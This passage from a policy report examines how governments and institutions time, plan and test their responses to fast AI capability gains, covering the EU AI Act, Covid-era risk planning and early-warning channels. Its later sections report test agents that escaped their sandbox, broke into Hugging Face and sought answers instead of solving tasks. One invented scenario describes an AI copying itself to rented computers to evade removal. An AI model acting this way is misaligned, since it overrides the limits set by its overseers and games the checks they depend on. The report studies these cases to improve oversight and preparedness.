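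The European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, but this does not yet guarantee protection. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 at that time. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It took only 22 days to send them, which suggests that the office had prepared them beforehand.

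By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, members of Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check. On this evidence, the step of obtaining authority was complete for the Act, carrying out had only begun, and no public record gives a date for the last step.

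### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Legislators delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems and by 24 months, to 2 August 2028, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cites the reasons for the delay given in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the new law. The technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Companies would have had to show that they met requirements whose technical details did not yet exist. The slowest step for these duties therefore came after the legislature had finished, and a faster vote in 2023 might only have lengthened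 the wait for standards.

The law that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed much faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the old deadline. That took 250 days, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly legislators can act, because they were amending a law instead of writing a new one, and the approaching deadline gave nearly everyone a reason to finish.

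Still, legislators amended the AI Act in eight months, which weakens the common complaint that it is difficult to amend. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had warned of this difficulty. Besides the postponement, legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the same day the Commission used its existing powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they kept "nudification" apps off their services.

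### How much changes during the delay

A quantity that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a response that takes L days. The table applies this formula to two doubling times for the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR's figure for the period since 2019 is 196 days, and more recent readings suggest four months.

| Response | Days | Growth at 196 days | Growth at four months |
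|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency order issued in ten days | 10 | 4% | 6% |
| Digital Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 250 | 2.4-fold | 4.2-fold |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | 69-fold | about 920-fold |
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 1,929 | about 920-fold | about 59,000-fold |

Rounding 1,198 days to 40 months changes the third row to 74-fold and 1,024-fold. The slower rate fits the years in which the EU negotiated the Act. The faster rate is a guess for a law that starts now and takes just as long.

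A system that can handle a 16-hour task today would, after 59,000-fold growth, handle one of more than 450 working years. Nobody knows how to test a system on tasks that long or whether the trend could last until then, so the 59,000-fold figure should not be treated as a forecast.

Even where the growth in task length is real, it doesn't measure growth in harm. Task length describes how often a system succeeds at well-defined tests, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) warns against equating benchmark results with reliability in an institution. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, what access they have and how well their targets defend themselves. An attack that takes a skilled person eight hours doesn't become 70 times as damaging when AI systems can manage tasks of 560 hours. Harm might stay near zero through most of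 the growth, then rise suddenly once a threshold is passed. The growth factor is more useful for estimating how outdated the facts behind a rule will be by the time it applies. A drafter who expects a factor of 70 should avoid writing today's AI abilities into the text.

### An order that took effect within hours

On 12 June 2026 at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Fable 5 had been released days earlier, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first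 known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government was quick because two of the six steps took almost no time. It already had the authority it needed, and one company could switch off the models centrally, so the order took effect for every user within hours. A software patch, by contrast, has to reach millions of machines with different owners, and a government letter cannot speed that up.

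The understanding step suffered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, before the government lifted the controls, the company added new guardrails against a risk Amazon researchers had identified, which suggests that there was something to fix.

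On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Most of the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal went to assessment and negotiation that would normally come before an order. Acting first can be right when waiting is dangerous, but an institution that times its responses should record such a case as a quick decision followed by a long assessment.

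A meeting is even easier to arrange than an order. In early May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model caused alarm, the US administration convened the heads of five technology companies. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that the administration proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, similar to the approval of medicines. The date of the meeting belongs under the deciding stage, because vetting would still need a legal basis, examiners and tests that everyone accepts.

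### Older names for the problem

Scholars of technology law call the gap between fast technology and slow rules the pacing problem. The term became established with a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that many laws are written as if society and technology stood still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. The second claim is about a trend, so a single law can't prove or refute it. Testing it would require step-by-step dates, like those given above, for many laws over several decades.

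Even a legislature that acts quickly may not know what law to write. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that while a technology is young, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. By the time a technology's harms are clear, other industries and people's habits depend on it, and controlling it has become expensive and slow.

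The AI Act illustrates the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, since its drafters wrote the proposal before they knew that general-purpose models would matter most. The order of June 2026 partly illustrates the second half. Fable 5 was only days old, yet withdrawing it threatened to disrupt companies whose software had already switched to it, in some cases automatically. If businesses can start depending on a model within a week, the period when control is easy may be much shorter than Collingridge had in mind.

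Xavier describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", a term he takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act too early may lock in weak measures, while those that wait for better evidence leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge adds that governments lose power over a technology as time passes, which makes waiting riskier than the lack of evidence alone would suggest. He advised favoring decisions that remain easy to correct.

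### Why a jump is harder than fast steady change

A hypothetical office receives 100 reports of software faults a month and can handle exactly 100. It starts hiring only once it falls behind, and because experienced staff have to train the newcomers, it can at most double its capacity every four months.

Suppose first that reports double at the start of the year and again after four and eight months, to 200, 400 and finally 800 a month. Throughout the year, the office can handle only half the reports it receives. After twelve months it has 2,800 unhandled reports, but by then it can handle 800 a month, so the backlog stops growing.

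Suppose instead that reports stay at 100 a month for eight months and then jump to 800. After twelve months the backlog is again 2,800, but the office has only just reached a capacity of 200. Its capacity doesn't match the number of incoming reports until month 20, when 6,800 are waiting. This office received fewer reports than the first over the first year, yet it ended up with more than twice the backlog because it had no reason to hire during the first eight months.

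The first office could also learn gradually. At 200 reports it might find that its forms were too long, and at 400 that nobody had authority to reject duplicates, and it could correct each fault before the next doubling. In the second office the faults all take effect at once, and some stay hidden because work piles up at the first weak step and too little reaches the later ones to test them. A sudden jump in capability therefore deprives an institution of warning and practice, even if it could have adapted to the same final level in stages.

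### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the idea that AI leaves institutions too little time. In their argument, "AI as normal technology", they separate the invention of a capability from its effect on society. Companies first have to build products, customers have to reorganise their work, and regulators have to allow the products' use. Each step limits how quickly AI can affect society. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

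In a review for Jotwell, a journal that recommends new legal writing, a legal scholar argues that if the effects are that far off, laws written now against catastrophic AI would aim at the wrong targets, much as safety rules written at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have. The review uses the early half of Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to wait.

The argument is strong for harms that occur only once someone adopts a system. Employers have to buy a hiring tool, connect it to their records and trust it before it can discriminate against anyone. If adoption takes decades, postponing the EU's high-risk duties by 16 months does little harm, and waiting for proper standards may even produce better rules.

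A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its patients' data to an attacker who uses one. According to the University of Maryland, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in code that had been in use for decades. The organisations running that code were exposed whether or not they had adopted AI. Attackers still need time to learn new tools and to turn a vulnerability into a break-in. But defenders also need time to buy, approve and install AI tools or patches through their ordinary procedures, so slow adoption can lengthen the period of danger.

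In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, while their separate argument about misuse relies on resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may have to turn to more burdensome and less effective measures. A guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, says institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. This is close to Schneier's call for prepared capacity. The remaining disagreement is over urgency, since Narayanan's slides describe society as "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks.

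Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, draws a different case for calm from history. He argues that institutions eventually absorbed the shocks of writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. This is true if the test is survival, but by his own account, governing the printing press took decades, and the Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population before society settled down again. We can learn little from eventual absorption about the damage done in the meantime, which a faster response would reduce. Makrehchi himself thinks AI carries risks of catastrophe and spreads more easily than nuclear technology. He concludes that governance must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow.

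Each kind of harm therefore needs its own comparison. A labour ministry can time its rules against how quickly employers buy hiring software, which surveys can measure. A hospital's security team has to measure its response time from the first day an attacker could have had the tool.

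## Choosing what to prepare and testing that it works

An institution that has timed its own response will usually find more weak steps than it has the resources to fix. Most governments set priorities by ranking risks according to how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, then spending most on those at the top. This works for floods and house fires, which have long records, but much less well for events that are rare or have never happened.

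### Putting a number on something new

When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic in any given year was 3%. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, says they based the figure on three pandemics in the twentieth century. If pandemics strike at random, three in a century is consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%.

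The uncertainty is greater for an event that has never happened. A hundred years without one cannot rule out a yearly chance of 3%. Threats that depend on recent AI systems have existed for about three years, and three years without an event cannot rule out a yearly chance of 60%.

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified ranking with a public version called the National Risk Register, requires far more precision than this. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the NSRA leaves out risks that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years, and emerging risks more than two years away. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, gives the horizon as two to five years. On either horizon, assessors would need to judge whether an event they have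 never seen has a one-in-100,000 or a one-in-1,000 chance of happening.

The UK Government assigns a department to plan for every risk on the list, so omissions matter. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the 2025 register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure rather than a sudden emergency. He adds in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the technology department keeps a separate AI register, which includes scenarios where people lose control of a system. The government has therefore considered such events, but outside the list it uses for emergency planning.

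### Influenza at the top of the list

Influenza topped the UK's risk assessments from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. For each risk, the responsible department describes a reasonable worst case, a scenario that is severe but plausible. A method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives a sensible reason for using this standard, which is that officials might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. In 2019 the reasonable worst case was 820,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic and 200 for any other emerging infectious disease.

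The figure of 200 came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003. The expert committee behind the scenario had called such an outbreak likely, but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond this. Planners kept the scenario and gave little weight to the caveat. Public Health England, the health agency at the time, called a few hundred cases "large scale" and never planned to do mass testing or contact tracing itself.

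The ranking was roughly right. A pandemic was at the top, and Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. The damage came from preparing for only one scenario, an influenza pandemic. Officials would have prepared for the wrong disease even if they had known that a pandemic would strike in 2020. They also assumed that influenza would spread whatever they did, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead and hardly considered how to stop the disease.

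After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it was already finding and isolating Covid-19 cases. This is some evidence that prepared institutions handle a shock better, since less prepared countries faced the same virus. But preparation may not explain the whole difference, because the MERS outbreak may also have changed how South Korean officials and the public behaved.

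Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK's civil contingencies office from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. Her office relied on adapting its existing capabilities quickly when something unexpected happened. She has a point, since nobody can write a plan for every disease. But a laboratory network that can expand is useful against most of them, and the UK did not have one.

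The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the NSRA in 2021, recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and giving likelihood less weight. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method to include multiple scenarios and, from 2027, will apply what it learns. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still picks out the most significant risks by likelihood and impact.

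### Starting from what an institution must be able to do

In capability-based planning, planners ask what they would have to be able to do in many different events, and invest in the abilities that many of those events require. The approach draws on robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND set out in 2003. Planners who use it look for choices that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another choice would do better in the most likely one. For example, a city might build a sea wall to the forecast height, but on foundations strong enough to carry another two metres. The stronger foundations cost more, but they let the city raise the wall if the forecast proves too low.

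Governments already do this on a national scale. The US Department of Homeland Security derived its 2007 Target Capabilities List from 15 planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of them concerned terrorism, which tilted the list towards terrorist attacks. In the UK, the National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 response capabilities, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged its findings for the first time. But the assessment measures those capabilities against the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it can miss the same things as the risk register.

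Mengesha and colleagues in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, adapted the approach to AI. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they set three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

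For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI system takes the decisive step without human approval. One combination might be many criminals directing AI tools against hospitals. Another might be one company's AI maintenance agent shutting down a power network by mistake. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers chose the most severe. Eight scenarios for each class would make 32, but the pilot uses 28 or 29.

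The aim is to produce varied scenarios, not to predict which one will happen. The researchers admit that the choice of questions still limits what planners can find. If British health planners had asked in 2010 whether a disease spreads before people feel ill, they would have had to consider something like Covid-19, though that question is easy to choose in hindsight. Writing the questions down at least lets critics see which ones are missing, which they couldn't do with a list of 15 hand-picked scenarios.

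Planners then write each capability as an action on a target, such as "contain a deployed AI service". The format rules out entries like "cyber resilience", which no one could test. The researchers listed 65 capabilities and rated some of them against each scenario on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this? | yes or no |
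| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far would it change the course of the crisis? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would its use do? | 1 to 3 |

An externality of 1 means spending only money and effort. A 3 means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk from the crisis. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, or 3 for a threat to human survival.

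The ratings depend on when a government acts, so raters split each scenario into points in time. They look for the earliest point when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know of it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that point. For the Deployable gate, they use the last point before delay would make the action weaker or more harmful, which gives the government the most time to improvise.

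### Choosing with different rules

A decision rule turns the ratings into a list of priorities. Mengesha and colleagues give two formulas:

no-regret score = number of scenarios where A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

insurance score = number of scenarios where N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

A no-regret measure is a preparation that helps in many possible futures and does little harm in any. Insurance measures prepare for catastrophes. A third rule, "decisive only", counts scenarios where E = 3 and X ≤ 2.

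In this invented example, a national agency compares three capabilities across four scenarios: criminals lock a hospital's patient records, vandals tamper with water pumps across the country, a self-spreading program halts payment systems worldwide, and an AI system copies itself to rented computers and evades removal. Each cell shows the answer for Necessary, then the scores for Effectiveness and Externalities.

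| Capability | Hospital (S = 1) | Water (S = 1) | Payments (S = 2) | Runaway AI (S = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene operators and software makers | no, 2, 1 | no, 2, 1 | no, 2, 1 | yes, 2, 1 |
| Restore systems from offline copies | yes, 3, 1 | yes, 3, 1 | no, 2, 1 | not applicable |
| Cut off AI services | no, 1, 3 | no, 1, 3 | yes, 2, 3 | yes, 3, 2 |

Counting the cells that satisfy each rule gives these scores:

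| Capability | No-regret | Insurance | Decisive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Restore | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Cut off | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each rule puts a different capability first. If the agency could afford two, it would choose convening and restoring under the no-regret rule, convening and cutting off under the insurance rule, and restoring and cutting off under the decisive rule. Each capability is in only two of the three pairs, so in this example the agency has to choose a rule first.

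The formulas have gaps. The insurance rule has no limit on side effects, so cutting off AI services earns a point in the payments scenario despite doing severe harm there. The same capability earns a no-regret point for the runaway AI, although it would do severe harm in the other three scenarios. It isn't a no-regret measure by the strict definition, so an agency should check for any externality of 3 before calling a measure no-regret.

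Neither formula uses the Deployable gate. An agency deciding what to fund in advance should apply the gate after using either formula, because a capability that staff could improvise in time needs little advance spending.

The choice of scenarios also acts as an implicit forecast. If the agency added two more scenarios like the hospital one, restoring would satisfy the no-regret rule in five of six scenarios instead of three of four, and cutting off would drop from a quarter to a sixth, even though no one had claimed that hospital attacks had become more likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem the method tries to avoid.

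### What the pilot found

The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They ask readers to treat the rankings as tentative.

Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked first under most rules. But when only decisive measures counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed AI service led with 32%. Coordination probably does well because it helps in almost any crisis and harms nobody, and because the no-regret rule counts how often a measure helps, not how much. It is also inexpensive. The researchers suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that its contacts at AI companies, software vendors and allied regulators would respond.

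Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, the defenders' chances of success multiply across capabilities, just as an attacker's do across the steps of a long cyberattack. If 12 capabilities each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all 12 work together only 28% of the time. A government that funds the top five on its list might therefore gain very little protection against this threat, however well it chose them. But the finding rests on one or two judgements per case about responses that no government has attempted, and raters may have been too quick to call a capability indispensable.

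The pilot offers some support for treating cyberattacks differently. Raters put the gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 36% for cyberattacks and 62% for loss of control. The gap is presumably smaller for cyberattacks because governments already have institutions that deal with them. A hospital or network operator may therefore get useful protection from one improvement at a time. Even so, raters thought 12 of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation.

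The method ranks what to prepare but doesn't set a budget. It covers what a government needs, but not which of those things it already has. It also doesn't specify when to act, which AI developers try to decide for themselves by setting triggers in advance.

### Testing the plan on paper

An institution can start with little effort by checking whether its existing documents would lead anyone to a decision. In *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026), Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University tested 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios with three levels of AI independence. At the lowest level, a student might use AI to help with drafting. At the middle level, an AI system might attend a class on the student's behalf, and at the highest it might represent the student in an appeal.

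For each case, he asked whether the documents recognised the situation, named someone who could decide, and gave that person criteria, a procedure and safeguards. A strong score on one of these could not make up for the absence of another. Of 75 cases, 55 had no complete route to a decision. The universities could handle 16 of 25 cases when AI only assisted, 4 of 25 when it did a task for someone, and none of 25 when it acted independently.

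In 50 cases the documents named a responsible role in general terms but did not give adequate criteria or a process. An institution that checks only whether someone is in charge would have passed all 50. However, the thresholds were strict, and Poudyal did all the coding himself from public documents. Staff may have internal procedures or may use good judgement. A desk test can find a gap in a plan, but it can't show that a complete plan works, because nobody has to answer a telephone or restore a server.

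### Testing the plan in practice

Suppose a hospital's plan is to restore patient records from offline copies within 12 hours. A useful exercise starts with the first sign of trouble, such as a nurse who can't open a file on a Friday evening. An exercise that starts with a declared emergency doesn't test whether staff can notice the problem and work out what it is. The organisers should remove at least one important person from the exercise without warning. Staff should restore a real copy onto separate machines and ring the software vendor's emergency number, rather than just say they would.

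An observer then times the same six steps of the response lag, from the nurse's report until nine-tenths of the wards can read their records. Waiting time again needs its own column, because finding someone who can approve the restoration may take much of the 12 hours.

The hospital should decide beforehand what counts as failure:

- The wards run out of time on paper records before the system returns.
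- Nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect the network.
- The restored records are incomplete.
- Staff succeed only through a method that one person knows.

The last item matters when that person leaves. In Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise in 2016, participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu response instead of the written plans.

### An exercise whose lessons were left undone

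Exercise Cygnus lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from across government, the health service, local agencies and prisons. The scenario was the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

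In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed what to do next. Hallett found that nobody at the meeting referred to the main conclusion and that the committee never met again. A board of officials took over the work, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while staff moved to planning for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading, 14 of the 22 lessons remained incomplete. Hancock told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

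Completing all 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus would not have been enough to prepare for Covid-19. The exercise began in week seven of a simulated influenza outbreak, so nobody practised stopping a disease early, and only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part. No exercise before Covid-19 tested mass contact tracing.

The diversion of staff also had some benefits. The former minister Oliver Dowden argued that preparing for a no-deal exit had made the UK "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra people whom it could redeploy. It had also learned more about supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. These were no-regret capabilities, since they were useful in a crisis that nobody had in mind when paying for them, but they could not make up for the lack of a testing system.

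Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of any exercise and a plan of action within six months. The UK has since held Exercise PEGASUS, its largest pandemic exercise. The exercise's initial findings informed a strategy in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office did not expect to deliver the full report until winter 2026, which would be well past Hallett's three-month deadline.

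### Cost, turnover and checks by an auditor

Preparations are easy to cut because most go unused in any given year. A break-even calculation helps an institution decide which to keep, even when nobody knows how likely the event is. A preparation that costs £2 million a year and would prevent £100 million of damage pays for itself if the event has more than a 2% chance of happening each year, so the institution only has to judge whether the chance is plausibly above 2%. If the preparation helps against several unrelated threats, the institution can roughly add their chances together. For threats to human survival, this calculation would justify almost any expense, so an institution has to set its budget for them another way.

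An institution's ability to respond also declines as staff move on and documents go out of date. If a quarter of staff change jobs each year, only 42% of the people who took part in an exercise will still be in post for the next one three years later. At that rate, a procedure that depends on four particular people has a 32% chance of still having all four after one year. The Cabinet Office reports that it has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, but that total includes anyone who has since moved to unrelated work. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s still influenced the capability list long after the threats had changed.

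An auditor can detect most of this without any expertise in AI or epidemics.

| The institution's claim | A check |
|---|---|
| We have a plan for this | Ask for the document, its date and the name of its owner |
| Our staff have the training | Compare the training records with today's staff list |
| We can call people in | Ring the numbers one night without warning |
| We have a reserve team | See whether other plans rely on the same people |
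| We learned from the last exercise | Choose three lessons and ask to see what changed |
| A board oversees the work | Read the dates of its meetings |

Several of these checks would have exposed the UK's problems before 2020. From 2008 to 2019, risk assessments repeatedly claimed that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, did not receive one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Checking the dates of the pandemic board's meetings would have revealed that it did not meet for a year.

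Checking whether several plans rely on the same people takes more work, but it matters most in a capability jump, when an institution may need its reserve repair staff, crisis managers and lawyers in the same week. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 have led the Cabinet Office to move resources away from other work. An auditor can add up the hours that all the plans require from each person during the first week of a crisis. If the head of network security is needed for 200 hours, at least one plan will fail, because a week has only 168.

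## Noticing a jump early and telling those who must act

A plan helps only once somebody knows it is time to use it. An institution outside the AI industry can learn of a capability jump through five main channels, most of which other people control.

| Channel | What it can reveal | When | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | what a new model can do on chosen tasks | before the public gets the model, often after staff have started using it | the developer |
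| Evaluators inside the company | unfinished models, internal failures, how staff handle them | within days, if their access is wide enough | the developer, through the terms of access |
| Incident reports | failures that meet a legal definition | after discovery, plus the time the law allows | the developer, then the agency that receives them |
| Whistleblowers | what a company knows but has not disclosed | whenever someone decides to take the risk | the employee, within the law's protection |
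| Attack data | what attackers already do to real systems | after the first attacks | the victims and their security companies |

Pre-release tests give no warning about models that a company never plans to release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack.

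OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A test of the finished product is therefore poor evidence of what the same model might do inside the company or if someone stole it. Scores can also mislead. The agents in July were looking for the answers instead of solving the tasks, so evaluators who read only the scores would have missed the more alarming ability recorded in the logs.

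Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. The closest evidence from 2026 on how this might work is a review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI let in after the July breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. On either account, the reviewers could explain what the agents did but not why the company failed to stop them. Anyone relying on embedded evaluators should therefore ask whether they can see unfinished models and whether they can alert a government without the company's permission.

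Periodic audits are less demanding but can easily miss the warning. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first internal sighting of agents on the internet and the start of the breach. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of coming during those 46 days.

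Whistleblowers can get around a company's limits on access, but only if the law protects the right people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's AI law, SB 53, narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a problem while fixing something else may not be covered.

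Attack data is the only channel that works without the developer's cooperation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. However, victims usually can't tell which model is attacking them, and many never report attacks. Hospitals or network operators that agree beforehand to share attack data would all learn from the first attack on any of them.

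### Deciding beforehand what a warning starts

An if-then commitment states that if a model reaches a measured level of capability, then a particular safeguard must be in place. AI developers publish such commitments in their safety frameworks, but any institution can write one. A network operator that uses the 32-step test attack described earlier might decide that if any model completes 16 steps, the security team will close remote access for contractors within 72 hours. Completing 16 steps is the trigger, an observation agreed beforehand that starts a stated action.

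The measure should be close to the feared harm, and it doesn't have to be a score. "An agent reached the internet without permission" is a good trigger because staff can check it in the logs with little interpretation.

The trigger must also be set below the danger level, because models keep improving while the institution responds. Suppose the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, and an institution tests every three months and needs another three to install a safeguard. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger at one test, and six months pass before the safeguard is working. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. If tasks of 24 hours are dangerous, the trigger should be no higher than about 8.5 hours, and lower still if attackers may have better tools than the testers. Testing monthly would allow a trigger of 12 hours,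 with fewer needless alarms.

Someone then has to certify that a model has crossed the line, preferably someone who loses nothing by saying so. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. A company can therefore write the trigger, run the test and interpret the result. It can also change the commitment. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines. An institution that depends on a developer's trigger should also have its own.

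The automatic response to a trigger should be small enough for a person on night duty to start and easy to reverse in the morning. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test run did not need to stop. With a written trigger for agents leaving their permitted area, the run would have stopped by default, and someone would have had to justify restarting it.

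### When people disagree about a crossing

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law by not following its own safety framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level in cybersecurity. The company disputed the claim and described the relevant passage in its safety report as a clarification. Fortune (2026) reported that the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The public had no ruling on the claim from anyone with access to the evidence.

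This dispute was about what a commitment required, so further testing of the model could not have settled it. People who write a commitment can prevent some such disputes by attaching two or three worked examples, one of them borderline, and by naming an outsider to interpret the text. If people disagree about a test result instead, they need a retest under conditions that both sides accepted in advance.

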